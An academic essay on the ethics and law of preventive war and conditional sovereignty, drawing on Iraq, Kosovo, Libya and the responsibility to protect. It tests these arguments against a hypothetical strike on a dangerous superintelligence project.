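After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush feared that a hostile state would give terrorists nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In a speech in June 2002 he seemed ready to treat an enemy's mere possession of such weapons as grounds for war, as Brown noted in *Self-Defense in an Imperfect World* (2003). In his National Security Strategy that September, Bush promised action against "emerging threats before they are fully formed". Force against a threat that has not yet formed is preventive, though his officials called this pre-emption.

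In October 2002 American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Security Council then unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which found Iraq in material breach of the 1991 ceasefire terms, gave it a final opportunity to comply and sent inspectors back. Over the next four months the inspectors made several hundred visits. They found missiles that exceeded the 150-kilometre range limit and began destroying them, but found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told the Council that he had seen no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Hans Blix, who led the other inspectors, said the remaining work would take months.

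The United States, Britain and Spain sought a further Security Council resolution and dropped it when they could not get enough votes. They argued that Resolution 678, which had authorised the war over Kuwait, still allowed force because Iraq had broken the ceasefire. Most international lawyers rejected that argument because the Council had never said that individual members could decide when the ceasefire was over.

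The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to look for the weapons, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stocks and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. It also concluded that Saddam had hoped to resume work once sanctions ended, so the invading governments were closer to right about his intentions than about his weapons.

Banta (2018), in *Grasping neither war nor peace*, cites an estimate of about half a million Iraqi deaths, most of them from the war's aftermath. The estimate comes from a household survey covering 2003 to 2011 and is very uncertain, with a range of 48,000 to 751,000 for the deaths the survey measured directly. Iraq Body Count, which records only reported deaths, listed more than 100,000 civilians killed by violence in the same years. The disorder also gave al-Qaeda a foothold in Iraq, from which the Islamic State group later grew.

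The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) predicted that the failure to find weapons in Iraq would all but rule out another war of this kind, because neither Americans nor other countries would agree to one. That forecast proved half right in 2026, when the Security Council did not approve an attack on Iran but the United States and Israel attacked anyway.

### The moral case for acting early

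Buchanan and Keohane start from the premise that states may sometimes use force to stop massive violations of basic human rights that are already under way. If the purpose of that permission is to protect people, it seems arbitrary to wait for the first deaths when there is good evidence that many will follow. Waiting can also make protection harder. Buchanan and Keohane point out that Britain and France had better reason to fear Germany in 1939 than in 1936, but by 1939 Germany was harder to stop.

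The duty to protect potential victims does not show that the other side has lost its protection from attack. Philosophers call someone liable to force if, because of what he has done, force against him would not wrong him. Buchanan holds that a state can become liable by wrongfully imposing a dire risk on others, even before anyone is hurt. According to Banta, Buchanan thinks the usual imminence test gives too much weight to timing and too little to evidence of unjust harm. Criminal law offers some support, because the police may arrest conspirators before they carry out their plan.

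The liability of a builder of a superintelligence in the desert would have to rest on risk alone, because the builder is not conspiring to hurt anyone. Burri (2019), in *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm*, calls an activity foreseeably risk-imposing if people may do it only while observing certain duties of care. Driving is an example. Philosophers disagree about whether a careful driver whose car goes out of control becomes liable to defensive force, but a driver who knew the brakes were faulty has a much weaker complaint against such force. By that reasoning, a builder that refuses to let anyone assess its system is easier to hold liable than one that takes every known precaution and still leaves some danger.

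The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a broader reason for acting early in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. One example would be a way for anyone to make a nuclear bomb at home from glass, metal and a battery. A few people among billions would want to use such a bomb, and ordinary policing could not find them all in time. Bostrom hypothesises that, if invention continues, the world will eventually acquire capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely unless it gains much stronger powers of prevention. These would include policing that can stop almost any individual and global governance that can stop almost any state.

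Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. He also warns that powers strong enough to prevent such a disaster could help a tyrant take permanent control of the world. The hypothesis gives a reason to build those powers, but he leaves open whether that reason outweighs the danger. The hypothesis supports force against a state only indirectly, since most of his argument concerns permanent institutions rather than a single war. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he had argued more directly that a powerful country or coalition might one day have to infringe another country's sovereignty without waiting for broad agreement.

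### How the scheme would work

Buchanan and Keohane agree that governments cannot be trusted to judge such cases alone, so they would permit preventive force only under a six-step procedure.

1. A government that wants to act enters into a contract with a diverse group of states, in which it agrees to accept an impartial review after the war.
2. It presents its evidence to the Security Council before using any force. Governments that oppose the action also put their reasons on record.
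3. The Council votes.
4. If the action goes ahead, an impartial body investigates whether each side's earlier statements were accurate and whether the force was proportionate.
5. Penalties follow from its findings. A government that attacked without good reason can owe compensation. If the attack proves justified, states that opposed it may have to help pay for reconstruction or keep the peace.
6. If the Council blocks the action, the government can take its case to a coalition of democratic states, which has its own checks before and after the use of force.

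A powerful country might promise compensation and then refuse to pay, so Buchanan and Keohane suggest that it deposit assets in advance, as the United States and Iran did when they settled the hostage crisis in 1981. An occupying power that failed the review would lose much of its say over the occupied country. The Council could also agree beforehand to treat votes on the review as procedural, so that no member could veto them. Article 51 now requires a state to report its use of force in self-defence, but the state writes the report itself and faces no penalty for a bad one.

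In 2003 the scheme would have required the United States to stake money and influence on its claim that Iraq had the weapons. France would have risked having to help pay for rebuilding Iraq if inspectors had later found them. These stakes would discourage governments from bluffing or exaggerating. A British inquiry found in 2016 that ministers had presented the evidence on Iraq with unjustified certainty, which the scheme would penalise. But an official American inquiry in 2005 found that intelligence analysts had been badly wrong and saw no sign that political pressure had changed their judgments, so a leader who sincerely believed the analysts might have accepted the bet.

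The penalties are less suited to extinction, because nobody would survive to collect from the states that had blocked a strike on the desert halls, whereas the builder could collect compensation for an unjustified strike. The scheme would therefore make governments more careful about proposing force than about blocking it. Reviewers could reduce this imbalance by checking each side's factual claims, such as whether the builder had tested its methods of control, and penalising false ones.

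### Lee's objection and the reply

The philosopher Steven Lee objected in *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005) that Buchanan and Keohane had not shown how a state could be liable to attack for aggression that others merely expect. In his view, no procedure can fill that gap. In *Preventive Intervention* (2007) he compares United Nations approval of a preventive war to a law that lets the police detain someone for a crime they expect him to commit, where the legislature's approval would not make the detention just.

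Lee replaces the idea of an imminent attack with that of an incipient one, which has begun but not yet landed. He argues that the law of conspiracy and attempt supports him, because it punishes people only after they have taken some step to carry out their plan. He thinks the step matters as proof of what they intended, but also because the law should leave people the chance to change their minds. He adds that a preventive war kills soldiers who have done nothing to the attacker and may not share their leaders' intentions.

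In *Justifying Preventive Force* (2005), Buchanan and Keohane argued that preventive force could be justified if an appropriate institutional process led to the decision. They thought accountability would also help keep the harm of toppling a government proportionate. On liability, Buchanan holds that a state that wrongfully imposes a dire risk has already acted, so force against it would not punish a mere intention.

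Lee has the better argument when the target is only a rival growing stronger, because gaining power wrongs nobody. The superintelligence builder is a harder case for him because it has no hostile intention but has taken many steps. In the notes to his 2005 article, Lee allows people to defend themselves against a blameless attacker, provided that the attacker is causing the harm, though he acknowledges that other philosophers disagree. The builder's good intentions would therefore not rule out force against it. On Lee's view, the case for force depends on whether the harm has begun. Pouring concrete for a data centre looks like preparation, whereas running a system that its engineers may be unable to stop looks much more like the start of an attack.

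McMahan (2004), in *War as Self-Defense*, offers a reason for the rules on preventive force between states to be less strict than domestic law. Normally, a person may not kill a sleeping man on the grounds that he will be dangerous tomorrow. But if a gang has locked a family in its home and plans to kill everyone in the morning, the family may kill the gang members while they sleep. States are often in the family's position because they have no police to call. However, the gang has already invaded the house, so the example supports force against a danger in progress more clearly than force against a predicted one.

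### What happens after the victory

Banta objects that the scheme does too little about the harm that follows a preventive war. He imagines that the 2003 invasion had met the scheme's conditions. In his version, people widely agree that Iraq has forbidden weapons and links to terrorists, few suspect the Americans of ulterior motives, a group of democracies supports the war, and the United States accepts a review afterwards. He then asks whether the occupation would have gone any better.

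Banta doubts it, because none of these changes would have altered how most Iraqis experienced the invasion. Research on occupations suggests that keeping order takes about 20 soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants. By that estimate Iraq, with about 25 million people, needed some 500,000 troops, and the United States never had 200,000 there. A plan to send half a million would have looked like conquest. The smaller force did not stop looters from stripping ministries and factories, and many Iraqis turned to militias for protection. The American administrator then dissolved an army of about 400,000 men and dismissed thousands of members of the ruling party. The scheme would not have prevented those decisions, and Banta thinks an insurgency would have begun even without them.

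Banta thinks that waiting would probably have led to fewer deaths. The worst outcome he considers is that terrorists use Iraqi weapons against the United States, which then fights a defensive war. This comparison could easily be wrong, because a nuclear explosion in a large city could kill hundreds of thousands of people before the defensive war started. His account of the occupation is more convincing because it is based on what happened.

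Bombing a data centre would not require occupying a country, so much of Banta's objection does not apply. But Lee warns that limited strikes may not stay limited. If a government can rebuild what it lost, the attacker has to keep bombing or replace the government. Trump bombed enrichment plants in Iran in June 2025 and called for the overthrow of the country's rulers eight months later.

Banta allows one exception, quoting McMahan: preventive war might be proportionate against a threat "near-apocalyptic in magnitude" if the threat, discounted for uncertainty, still outweighed the certain harms of war. Human extinction would clearly be large enough, so whether the exception covers it depends on how the threat is discounted.

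### The arithmetic of unlimited stakes

Suppose that intelligence agencies suspect a government of building a bomb that could kill a million people. All the figures here are invented. There is a 40 per cent chance that the agencies are wrong and no bomb exists. If they are right, there is a 5 per cent chance that the government will use it. A war has a 50 per cent chance of preventing that, and would kill 200,000 people. The expected number of lives saved is

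0.6 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 15,000.

The war would kill about thirteen times as many people as it could be expected to save. If the danger were instead the extinction of eight billion people and every probability stayed the same, the expected number saved would rise to 120 million. The war would then look like an easy choice, even though the evidence would be no better.

The first three numbers multiply to a 1.5 per cent chance, *q*, that the war would avert a real catastrophe. If *L* is the number of lives at stake and *W* the number of deaths from war, then on this simple reckoning war saves lives on balance whenever *q* × *L* > *W*, so the smallest chance that justifies it is *W* divided by *L*. *W* is 200,000 throughout the table. The last row includes future generations, assuming that a billion people are alive at any time for the next billion years and that each lives for a century.

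| Lives at stake (*L*) | Smallest chance that justifies the war |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 5 |
| 8 billion | 1 in 40,000 |
| 10 million billion | 1 in 50 billion |

No intelligence agency can show that the chance of a danger is below one in 50 billion, so an anonymous rumour would be enough to justify an attack. Justifying a war that killed 100 million people would take a chance of only one in 100 million. If *L* grows without limit, the required chance falls towards zero, and almost any suspicion about almost any country justifies attacking it. The accused country could make the same calculation about its accusers and strike them first.

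Governments have reasoned in a similar way. According to Ron Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Dick Cheney, by then vice-president, said that if there was a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain. The standard in the last row of the table would justify acting at probabilities far below 1 per cent.

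### Three ways to limit it

The calculation left out the chance that the war would itself bring about a catastrophe. A strike could lead to a nuclear exchange, or it could drive other builders to work in secret and take fewer precautions. Let *r* be the chance that war causes a catastrophe as large as the one it is meant to prevent. War then saves lives on balance only if *q* × *L* > *W* + *r* × *L*. Dividing both sides by *L* gives

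*q* > *W*/*L* + *r*.

As *L* grows, *W*/*L* approaches zero and the condition becomes *q* > *r*. The size of the stakes then no longer affects the result, and war passes the test only if it is more likely to prevent the catastrophe than to cause one. If *q* is 1.5 per cent, a war that carries a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe fails. A suspicion that puts *q* at one in a million would justify war only if the war's own risk were even lower, and nobody could show that about a war against a major power.

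This correction removes the absurd results only if people estimate *r* honestly. A government that wants a war can persuade itself that the risk is zero. Nuclear war might also kill billions without causing extinction, and someone who gives great weight to future generations would count that as a much smaller loss than extinction. Two tiny probabilities are also very hard to compare when both are guesses.

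A minimum standard of evidence would help with that. States could refuse to consider force unless independent experts had confirmed that the dangerous project exists and explained how it could cause the harm. The tribunal in the Trail Smelter case required clear and convincing evidence of injury from fumes, and a war should require at least as much. In *Striking First* (2008), Michael Doyle, a scholar of international relations, proposed four standards for preventive force, which Banta summarises as the amount of expected harm, its likelihood, the legitimacy of the response, and its legality. Doyle multiplies them, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. That is reasonable for ordinary threats, but unlimited harm could make up for any weakness in the evidence. His method would need a minimum likelihood below which force is ruled out, however great the expected harm.

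Any minimum probability is somewhat arbitrary. A minimum of 1 per cent would require states to ignore a 0.9 per cent chance that everyone will die. A standard for the quality of the evidence is easier to defend, because ignoring a small risk seems more reckless when it is well supported than when it is only a rumour. States could also respond to weaker evidence with inspections or export controls and keep the strictest standard for force.

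Lee draws on David Luban and Michael Walzer to argue that everyone may be better off if no government tries to work out when a preventive war is justified. States tend to assume the worst about rivals. Each preventive war also makes the next one easier to start, gives aggressors an excuse, and leaves peaceful countries less sure that they are safe. In *Preventive Intervention After 9/11*, Lee considers a rule that would permit such wars with the approval of an international body. He doubts that it would work as well as a ban, which draws a clear line, because applying the rule would require judgments that are controversial and open to bias.

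Iraq supports Lee's argument. A government that had followed the ban in 2003 would have avoided a disaster without having to judge the intelligence correctly. But a rule is justified by its results over many cases, where many good results outweigh an occasional bad one. If a bad result is extinction, there will be no later cases to make up for it. Jean Bethke Elshtain, whom Banta follows, would treat preventive war as a temporary exception in a supreme emergency, without writing it into the rules. This would keep the general ban clear, although a government in an emergency would still have to decide whether the exception applied.

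### Who counts as a responsible state

People who want "responsible states" to stop an endangering state often assume that everyone knows which states are responsible, and they usually have democracies in mind. Brookings' *Preventive War a Useful Tool* argues that a joint decision by elected governments would have more legitimacy than a decision by one of them, and that a state unable to persuade its democratic peers should hesitate. It gives Iraq as an example, and France, Germany and Canada did oppose the invasion. But Britain, Spain, Australia and Poland, also democracies, supported it, and the White House listed more than 40 governments as supporters. A vote among democracies might have stopped the war, or it might have given legitimacy to a mistaken one.

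Buchanan and Keohane later turned against the last step of their own scheme. In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, which deals mainly with humanitarian emergencies, they still credit established democracies with a free press, a commitment to human rights and strong checks on their leaders, but they now doubt that this is enough. Democratic leaders answer to their own voters, so they may pay too little attention to the foreigners they bomb. China and Russia would see the coalition as a hostile alliance and might stop cooperating on other matters. Buchanan and Keohane also criticise a proposed treaty for a "concert of democracies" because its members would promise not to use force against one another, and so would exempt themselves from the intervention they could authorise against others.

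That exemption would be indefensible for superintelligence. The United States is a democracy and home to several of the companies most likely to build it. A country's form of government may help others predict whether it will listen to warnings, but if critics are right about the danger, an American system would be as uncontrollable and deadly as a Chinese one.

It makes more sense to judge responsibility by what a government does when it proposes force. It should publish as much of its evidence as it safely can, and let inspectors hold its own laboratories to the limits it demands of its rival. It should deposit money to compensate the victims if it is wrong, and it should not stand to gain from the rival's defeat. Few governments would meet these conditions. Israel was keeping its nuclear complex at Dimona closed to inspectors when it bombed Iraq's reactor, and a country racing to build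 a superintelligence could not responsibly bomb its competitor for doing the same. A small state with no AI industry could meet the conditions more easily but would probably lack the means to use force, so the states best placed to judge may not be the ones able to act.

Fabre proposes a separate body to judge calls for force, but only the Security Council could still authorise an attack, so a permanent member could veto one on its own project. Buchanan and Keohane's original fallback avoids the veto. They quote the political scientist Inis Claude, who compared the veto to a fuse that stops the Council from acting when great powers are in sharp conflict. A coalition that bypassed the veto to attack a great power's data centres could start the kind of war that the veto is meant to prevent.

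Buchanan and Keohane prefer contracts to the coalition. In such a contract, a democratic government agrees in advance that named partners may intervene if, for example, a violent coup removes it. The government could cancel the contract at any time while it lawfully held power, and the Security Council could annul it with nine votes and no veto. A similar contract might let a country's partners shut down an AI project that its own government could no longer control, but it would give them no rights over a government that refused to sign.

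## Kosovo and Libya: sovereignty made conditional on a state's conduct

Yugoslavia had not agreed to foreign intervention when NATO, the American-led military alliance, began bombing it on 24 March 1999. NATO governments said they were protecting the Albanians of Kosovo, then a province of Serbia, from their own rulers. In 2011 the UN Security Council authorised force in Libya for a similar purpose. Supporters of both campaigns argued that a government's sovereignty depends on how it treats its people. If so, a government that endangers everyone might also lose the protection of sovereignty.

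### What sovereignty protects

The main arguments for sovereignty concern people more than governments. A people that governs itself can make its own laws and its own mistakes, and even a well-meaning foreign ruler takes that away. Independence movements in Asia and Africa appealed to this right of self-determination when they broke up the colonial empires. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that people who have not won freedom for themselves seldom keep it. In *Defining Down Sovereignty*, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni (2016) quotes the Sudanese diplomat Francis Deng, who observed that people nearly always greet foreign involvement with both gratitude and hostility, even when they need the help.

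Weak states have the most to gain from a rule that protects all states alike because, unlike strong states, they often cannot keep foreign armies out on their own. In April 2000 the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, declared at a summit in Havana that humanitarian intervention had no legal basis in the UN Charter. Many of its members had been colonies within living memory, and the colonial powers had often claimed to rule for the inhabitants' good.

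A general ban on intervention also deprives aggressors of excuses. Hitler claimed in 1938 to be rescuing ethnic Germans from persecution in Czechoslovakia. Vladimir Putin claimed in 2022 to be stopping a genocide in eastern Ukraine, but in March of that year the International Court of Justice said it had seen no evidence of one. Etzioni cites a finding that governments that made humanitarian claims for ten interventions before 1999 did so most stridently where the humanitarian motive was weakest.

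Still, sovereignty has never been absolute. International law has long forbidden a state to take too much water from a river it shares with a neighbour, even if it pumps the water out on its own soil. Weaker states have accepted exceptions too. In July 2000, three months after the Havana summit, African governments adopted the African Union's founding treaty, which lets the Union intervene in a member state over war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity. They seem to have objected less to intervention itself than to letting outsiders decide on it.

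### Kosovo

Slobodan Milošević, Serbia's leader and later Yugoslavia's president, took away most of Kosovo's autonomy in 1989. By 1998 his forces were fighting an Albanian guerrilla group, the Kosovo Liberation Army, and had driven more than 200,000 people from their homes. The Security Council found a threat to peace in the region and demanded a ceasefire, but it did not authorise force, and Russia would probably have vetoed a resolution that did. Peace talks in France failed in March 1999.

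NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days. Nobody had attacked a NATO member, and the alliance did not claim self-defence. Article 53 of the UN Charter forbids regional organisations to take enforcement action without the Security Council's authorisation. Two days into the campaign, Russia, Belarus and India proposed a resolution demanding that the bombing stop, and the Council rejected it by twelve votes to three. That vote did not make the bombing lawful, though some of NATO's defenders treated it as approval. If failing to condemn a war made it lawful, a permanent member could legalise its own wars by vetoing every condemnation.

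Defenders of the bombing also pointed to India's intervention in East Pakistan in 1971, Vietnam's overthrow of the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, and Tanzania's overthrow of Idi Amin in Uganda in 1979. All three interventions stopped mass killing, but they are poor evidence of a new customary right of humanitarian intervention, because the governments justified them mainly as self-defence and hardly claimed such a right.

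Yugoslav forces expelled about 850,000 Albanians from Kosovo during the war, most of them after NATO's bombing began. Critics concluded that NATO had brought on the disaster it claimed to be preventing. NATO's supporters replied that Milošević had already prepared the expulsions, and that nearly all the refugees went home within months because he lost. Human Rights Watch estimated that the bombing killed about 500 civilians. After the war, Albanian reprisals drove out many of Kosovo's Serbs and Roma.

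The Swedish government set up an independent commission under the South African judge Richard Goldstone and the Swedish politician Carl Tham. As RFE/RL reported in 2000, the commission found NATO's bombing illegal because the Security Council had not approved it in advance, but legitimate because diplomacy had been exhausted. It drew from Kosovo "a valuable lesson of skepticism and caution" and did not welcome a new era of humanitarian intervention. It wanted governments to clarify the law.

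This verdict resembles how most people would judge a driver who runs a red light to save a dying passenger, except that the driver has to answer to a court. Goldstone and Tham's commission had no power to impose anything on NATO, and it gave its opinion a year after the war ended. Other governments can call their own wars illegal but legitimate without waiting for a commission to agree.

### The responsibility to protect

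Extremists killed some 800,000 people in Rwanda in 1994. Kofi Annan asked governments how the world should respond to another such massacre if humanitarian intervention was an unacceptable assault on sovereignty. Canada set up the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty to find an answer. Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, and the Algerian diplomat Mohamed Sahnoun chaired it. The commission's 2001 report, *The Responsibility to Protect*, took up Deng's idea that sovereignty is a form of responsibility. A government has the first duty to protect its people, and if it fails, the duty passes to other states.

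The commission set two thresholds for military intervention. One was large-scale loss of life, "actual or apprehended", whether from deliberate action, neglect or a state's inability to act. This threshold did not require genocidal intent. The other was large-scale ethnic cleansing, by killing, expulsion, terror or rape. The commission also asked for a right intention, force only as a last resort, proportionate means and a reasonable prospect of success.

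Governments adopted a narrower version four years later. In paragraph 138 of the UN General Assembly's *2005 World Summit Outcome* (2005), each state accepted a responsibility to protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. In paragraph 139, they said they were prepared to act together through the Security Council, "on a case-by-case basis", if peaceful means proved inadequate and national authorities were manifestly failing to protect their people from those crimes. The United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect* says that this version left out some of the commission's proposals.

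| | The commission in 2001 | The summit in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing | Genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing, crimes against humanity |
| Does neglect count? | Yes, if it costs many lives | Only neglect that lets somebody commit one of the four crimes |
| Who may authorise force? | The Security Council first, with other bodies as a fallback | The Security Council |

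Politically, the summit meant that a government that massacred its own citizens could no longer call this a domestic matter without contradicting a commitment all UN members had made. But it created no new right to use force. The Council could already authorise force under Chapter VII, and NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia would have been just as illegal after 2005 as before.

The limits of that commitment became clear in May 2008, when Cyclone Nargis killed about 138,000 people in Myanmar and the ruling generals obstructed foreign aid. Bernard Kouchner, the French foreign minister, suggested that the Council invoke the responsibility to protect and have aid delivered without the generals' permission. China and others objected that the doctrine did not cover natural disasters, and the Council did not act. Evans thought the doctrine might apply, but only if the generals' neglect was grave enough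 to count as a crime against humanity, one of the four crimes it covered. The commission's 2001 text would have applied directly, because it included natural disasters that a government could not or would not cope with.

### Libya

An uprising against Muammar Gaddafi began in eastern Libya in February 2011. The Security Council imposed an arms embargo, froze assets and referred the situation to the International Criminal Court. Gaddafi's forces nevertheless retook one town after another, and by mid-March they were approaching Benghazi, the rebels' main city. On 17 March the Council adopted Resolution 1973, which authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, banned flights over Libya and ruled out a foreign occupation force in any part of the country.

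The United Nations' *Security Council Approves 'No-Fly Zone' over Libya, Authorizing 'All Necessary Measures'* (2011) records ten votes in favour and none against, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining. Alain Juppé, the French foreign minister, told the Council that it might have only hours left to act. The Russian ambassador complained that nobody had explained who would enforce the resolution or what its limits would be. India objected that the Council was acting on "very little clear information", since the UN envoy had not yet reported. Brazil feared that force would do Libyan civilians more harm than good. China said it had let the resolution pass because the Arab League and the African Union wanted action.

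French, British and American forces began attacking two days later, and Gaddafi's troops fell back from Benghazi. The campaign lasted another seven months. In April, Barack Obama, David Cameron and Nicolas Sarkozy wrote jointly that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power. The African Union proposed a ceasefire the same month. Gaddafi said he accepted it, but the rebels refused because it would have left him in office. In October, rebels killed him after NATO aircraft hit his convoy.

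The states that intervened in Libya argue that they could not protect civilians from Gaddafi without fighting his government. Lord Richards, who headed Britain's armed forces during the campaign, told a parliamentary inquiry that one aim "morphed almost ineluctably into the other", according to the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence*. The British government maintained that its objective had always been to protect civilians and promote stability, and that it was right to strike military sites once Gaddafi had failed to carry out a ceasefire, as Middle East Eye's *UK government rejects MPs' criticism of Libya intervention* reports. The argument is serious because a ruler who intends to massacre a city remains a threat to it for as long as he commands an army.

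Protecting civilians cannot explain the whole campaign, though. When rebels besieged Gaddafi's home town of Sirte that autumn, they endangered the civilians inside, yet NATO went on bombing the defenders. A mandate to protect civilians from whoever threatened them would have required NATO to be more even-handed. The committee also questioned the danger to Benghazi. DW's *David Cameron blamed for flawed Libya intervention* reports its finding that the British government had no credible evidence of a direct threat to civilians, and that the bombing had hastened Libya's collapse. India had raised a similar doubt about the evidence on the night of the vote. Juppé would presumably answer that waiting for better evidence might have meant waiting until civilians had been killed, and since no massacre took place in Benghazi, nobody can prove him wrong.

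Rival governments and militias fought over Libya for years afterwards, and weapons from its depots reached rebels in Mali. Gaddafi had given up a nuclear weapons programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West, so his death discouraged other rulers from making similar deals.

A mandate to stop a superintelligence project could widen in the same way if the engineers in the desert rebuilt after each strike. Brazil proposed remedies in November 2011 under the name "responsibility while protecting", asking the Council to set clear limits on force and to monitor how states used it. For the data centre, the Council could name the sites that states may strike and set an expiry date for the authority. The drawback is that a permanent member could veto any renewal, so the builder might wait for the authority to expire.

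### The votes over Syria

Syria's government was shooting protesters by the spring of 2011. On 4 October Russia and China vetoed a Security Council resolution that condemned the repression and threatened to consider sanctions but did not authorise force. The Russian ambassador said the Council could not consider Syria apart from the Libyan experience. Russia vetoed more than a dozen further resolutions on Syria over the following years, often with China, while the war killed several hundred thousand people.

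Russia had other reasons to shield Syria, since it sold weapons to the government and had a naval base on the Syrian coast. Better evidence of Libya's influence comes from countries with less at stake. South Africa had voted for Resolution 1973, but in October 2011 it abstained on a draft resolution on Syria, as did India and Brazil. In February 2012 India and South Africa voted for a new draft that expressly ruled out authorising force. It won 13 of the 15 votes, but Russia and China vetoed it, as they had the October draft. Libya had made several governments wary of open-ended mandates, but it probably gave Russia an argument for a policy it would have followed anyway.

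### From one population to everyone

The desert builder, a government that risks everyone's death while hoping to cure diseases, is not committing any of the four crimes. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, and crimes against humanity require an attack on civilians. War crimes happen in armed conflicts, and ethnic cleansing is a deliberate expulsion. The commission's 2001 wording would fit far better, because an extinction that scientists foresee is an "apprehended" loss of life and refusing to take precautions is neglect. But governments had that wording available in 2005 and chose the four crimes instead.

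Under the responsibility to protect, a state can lose its protection for killing thousands of its own citizens but not for risking billions of lives, partly because the doctrine was meant for a different problem. When a government massacres its own people, other states may have suffered no wrong themselves, so they need a reason to get involved. Foreigners whom a superintelligence might kill already have a reason, as the farmers downwind of the Trail smelter did. They need a body with the authority to order force against a risk, and the doctrine leaves that authority with the Security Council, where it already was.

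Some reasons for respecting sovereignty apply more strongly to the builder than others. Many Kosovo Albanians and Libyan rebels had asked for outside help, whereas the builder's citizens may be proud of the project, and bombing it would override their choice. But self-determination covers only a people's own affairs. A national vote could not entitle them to drain a shared river, let alone to risk killing their neighbours. The fear that powerful states would use false pretexts to dominate others is harder to answer, because those states would decide which programmes endangered humanity and would be unlikely to include their own.

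Extending the responsibility to protect might still help politically, as the 2005 World Summit did. Governments could declare that every state has a responsibility not to expose humanity to extinction, without saying anything new about the use of force. A state that had joined the declaration would then find it awkward to call its AI data centres a domestic matter.

### Etzioni's added responsibility

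Etzioni proposes a similar addition, but his would permit force. He would make sovereignty conditional on preventing international terrorism as well as on protecting one's own people. He imagines soldiers who cross a border, attack civilians and go home. Hardly anyone would say that their country's sovereignty shields them from a counterattack, and he sees no reason why attacking out of uniform should make them safer. If a state will not or cannot stop terrorists from using its territory, he argues, it gives up the relevant part of its sovereignty, and the countries under attack may strike if the international community fails to act.

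He would adjust the response to the state's involvement, with more warning and more limited strikes the less clear it is that the government controls the terrorists. He argues that a region falls outside a government's sovereignty if the government has lost all control of it, though he accepts that this is not the position under international law. He also opposes using force to change regimes, because it often ends in dictatorship, anarchy or civil war, and because the doctrine would lose the support of China and Russia.

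Much of this could apply to a private company building a superintelligence in a country too weak to regulate it. Other states could warn the government, offer to help it shut the project down, and limit any strike to the data center. But in Etzioni's test, the soldiers have already attacked someone. He argues for striking back at people who ignored a border first, which the company has not done.

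His proposal also does not firmly settle who decides. He wants the United Nations to judge whether a state has failed its own people, but he would let a country that terrorists have attacked act on its own judgment if international action fails. By his own account, American support for the Afghan mujahideen in the 1980s resembled Iran's support for Hezbollah, yet few people would conclude that the Soviet Union was entitled to bomb the United States. If the responsibility binds only countries too weak to retaliate, it exposes them to the treatment they rely on sovereignty to prevent.

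### Sovereignty for humanity's sake

The legal scholar Anne Peters argues in *Humanity as the A and Ω of Sovereignty* (2009) that sovereignty has no value independent of people. In her account, it derives its legal standing from humanity, by which she means the principle that the law must respect and promote human rights, interests, needs and security. When a state's sovereignty conflicts with human rights, she would start from a presumption in favour of humanity rather than weigh the two as equals.

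On this view, a state cannot appeal to sovereignty to defend a project that risks destroying humanity, because sovereignty exists for the sake of human beings. Peters's principle fits existential danger better than the four crimes do, because it does not depend on criminal intent or on whose citizens are at risk.

It is less clear that judges would put humanity first. In 1996 the International Court of Justice considered whether a state could ever lawfully use nuclear weapons, and said it could not reach a definite conclusion about an extreme case of self-defence in which the state's survival was at stake. The question would have been easier for a court that put humanity first without reservation.

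Even if Peters is right, her principle does not permit other states to bomb the data centres. It removes one of the builder's legal defences, but the ban on force also exists for humanity's sake.

### Whether each exception weakens the rule

Lee's preference for a ban that draws a clear line is also relevant to intervention. An exception for existential danger would require governments to agree on what might happen in a country years later, rather than on what is happening there now, as an exception for atrocities does. Governments also stretch the exceptions they already have. Russia cited Kosovo when it annexed Crimea in 2014, and Donald Trump cited Iran's killing of protesters among his reasons for the war of 2026.

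Etzioni cites the political scientist Alex Bellamy's reply that the doctrine has not become a smokescreen for national interests. That was easier to believe in 2016 than it is now. But Russia and Trump acted without Security Council authorization, so they were not using the exception that governments agreed to in 2005. Putin would probably have found another excuse if the idea of a responsibility to protect had not existed.

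The African Union's experience suggests that an exception under collective control need not spread. Its members have had a treaty right to intervene against atrocities for more than two decades and have never used it. They came close in December 2015, when the Union's security council approved a force of 5,000 for Burundi, but Burundi's government refused to admit the troops and African leaders backed down. Collective control may therefore prevent action as well as abuse, and failing to act would do much more harm if the danger were extinction.

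China's ambassador to the United Nations accepted the doctrine for the four crimes in 2006, but said it was not appropriate "to expand, willfully to interpret or even abuse this concept". Trying to add superintelligence to it could therefore lose China's support for protecting people from genocide and gain nothing. States worried about superintelligence would do better to negotiate a separate treaty, or to ask the Security Council to determine that there is a threat to the peace.

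### The norm in 2026

Governments still use the doctrine's language. The Secretary-General marked its twentieth anniversary in 2025 with a report whose title refers to "20 years of commitment to principled and collective action". The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *R2P References in United Nations General Assembly Resolutions* (2025) numbers its entries up to 45, the last two from 22 December 2025. Some references are slight. One of that day's resolutions, on terrorism, only reaffirms that states have the primary responsibility to protect people throughout their territory.

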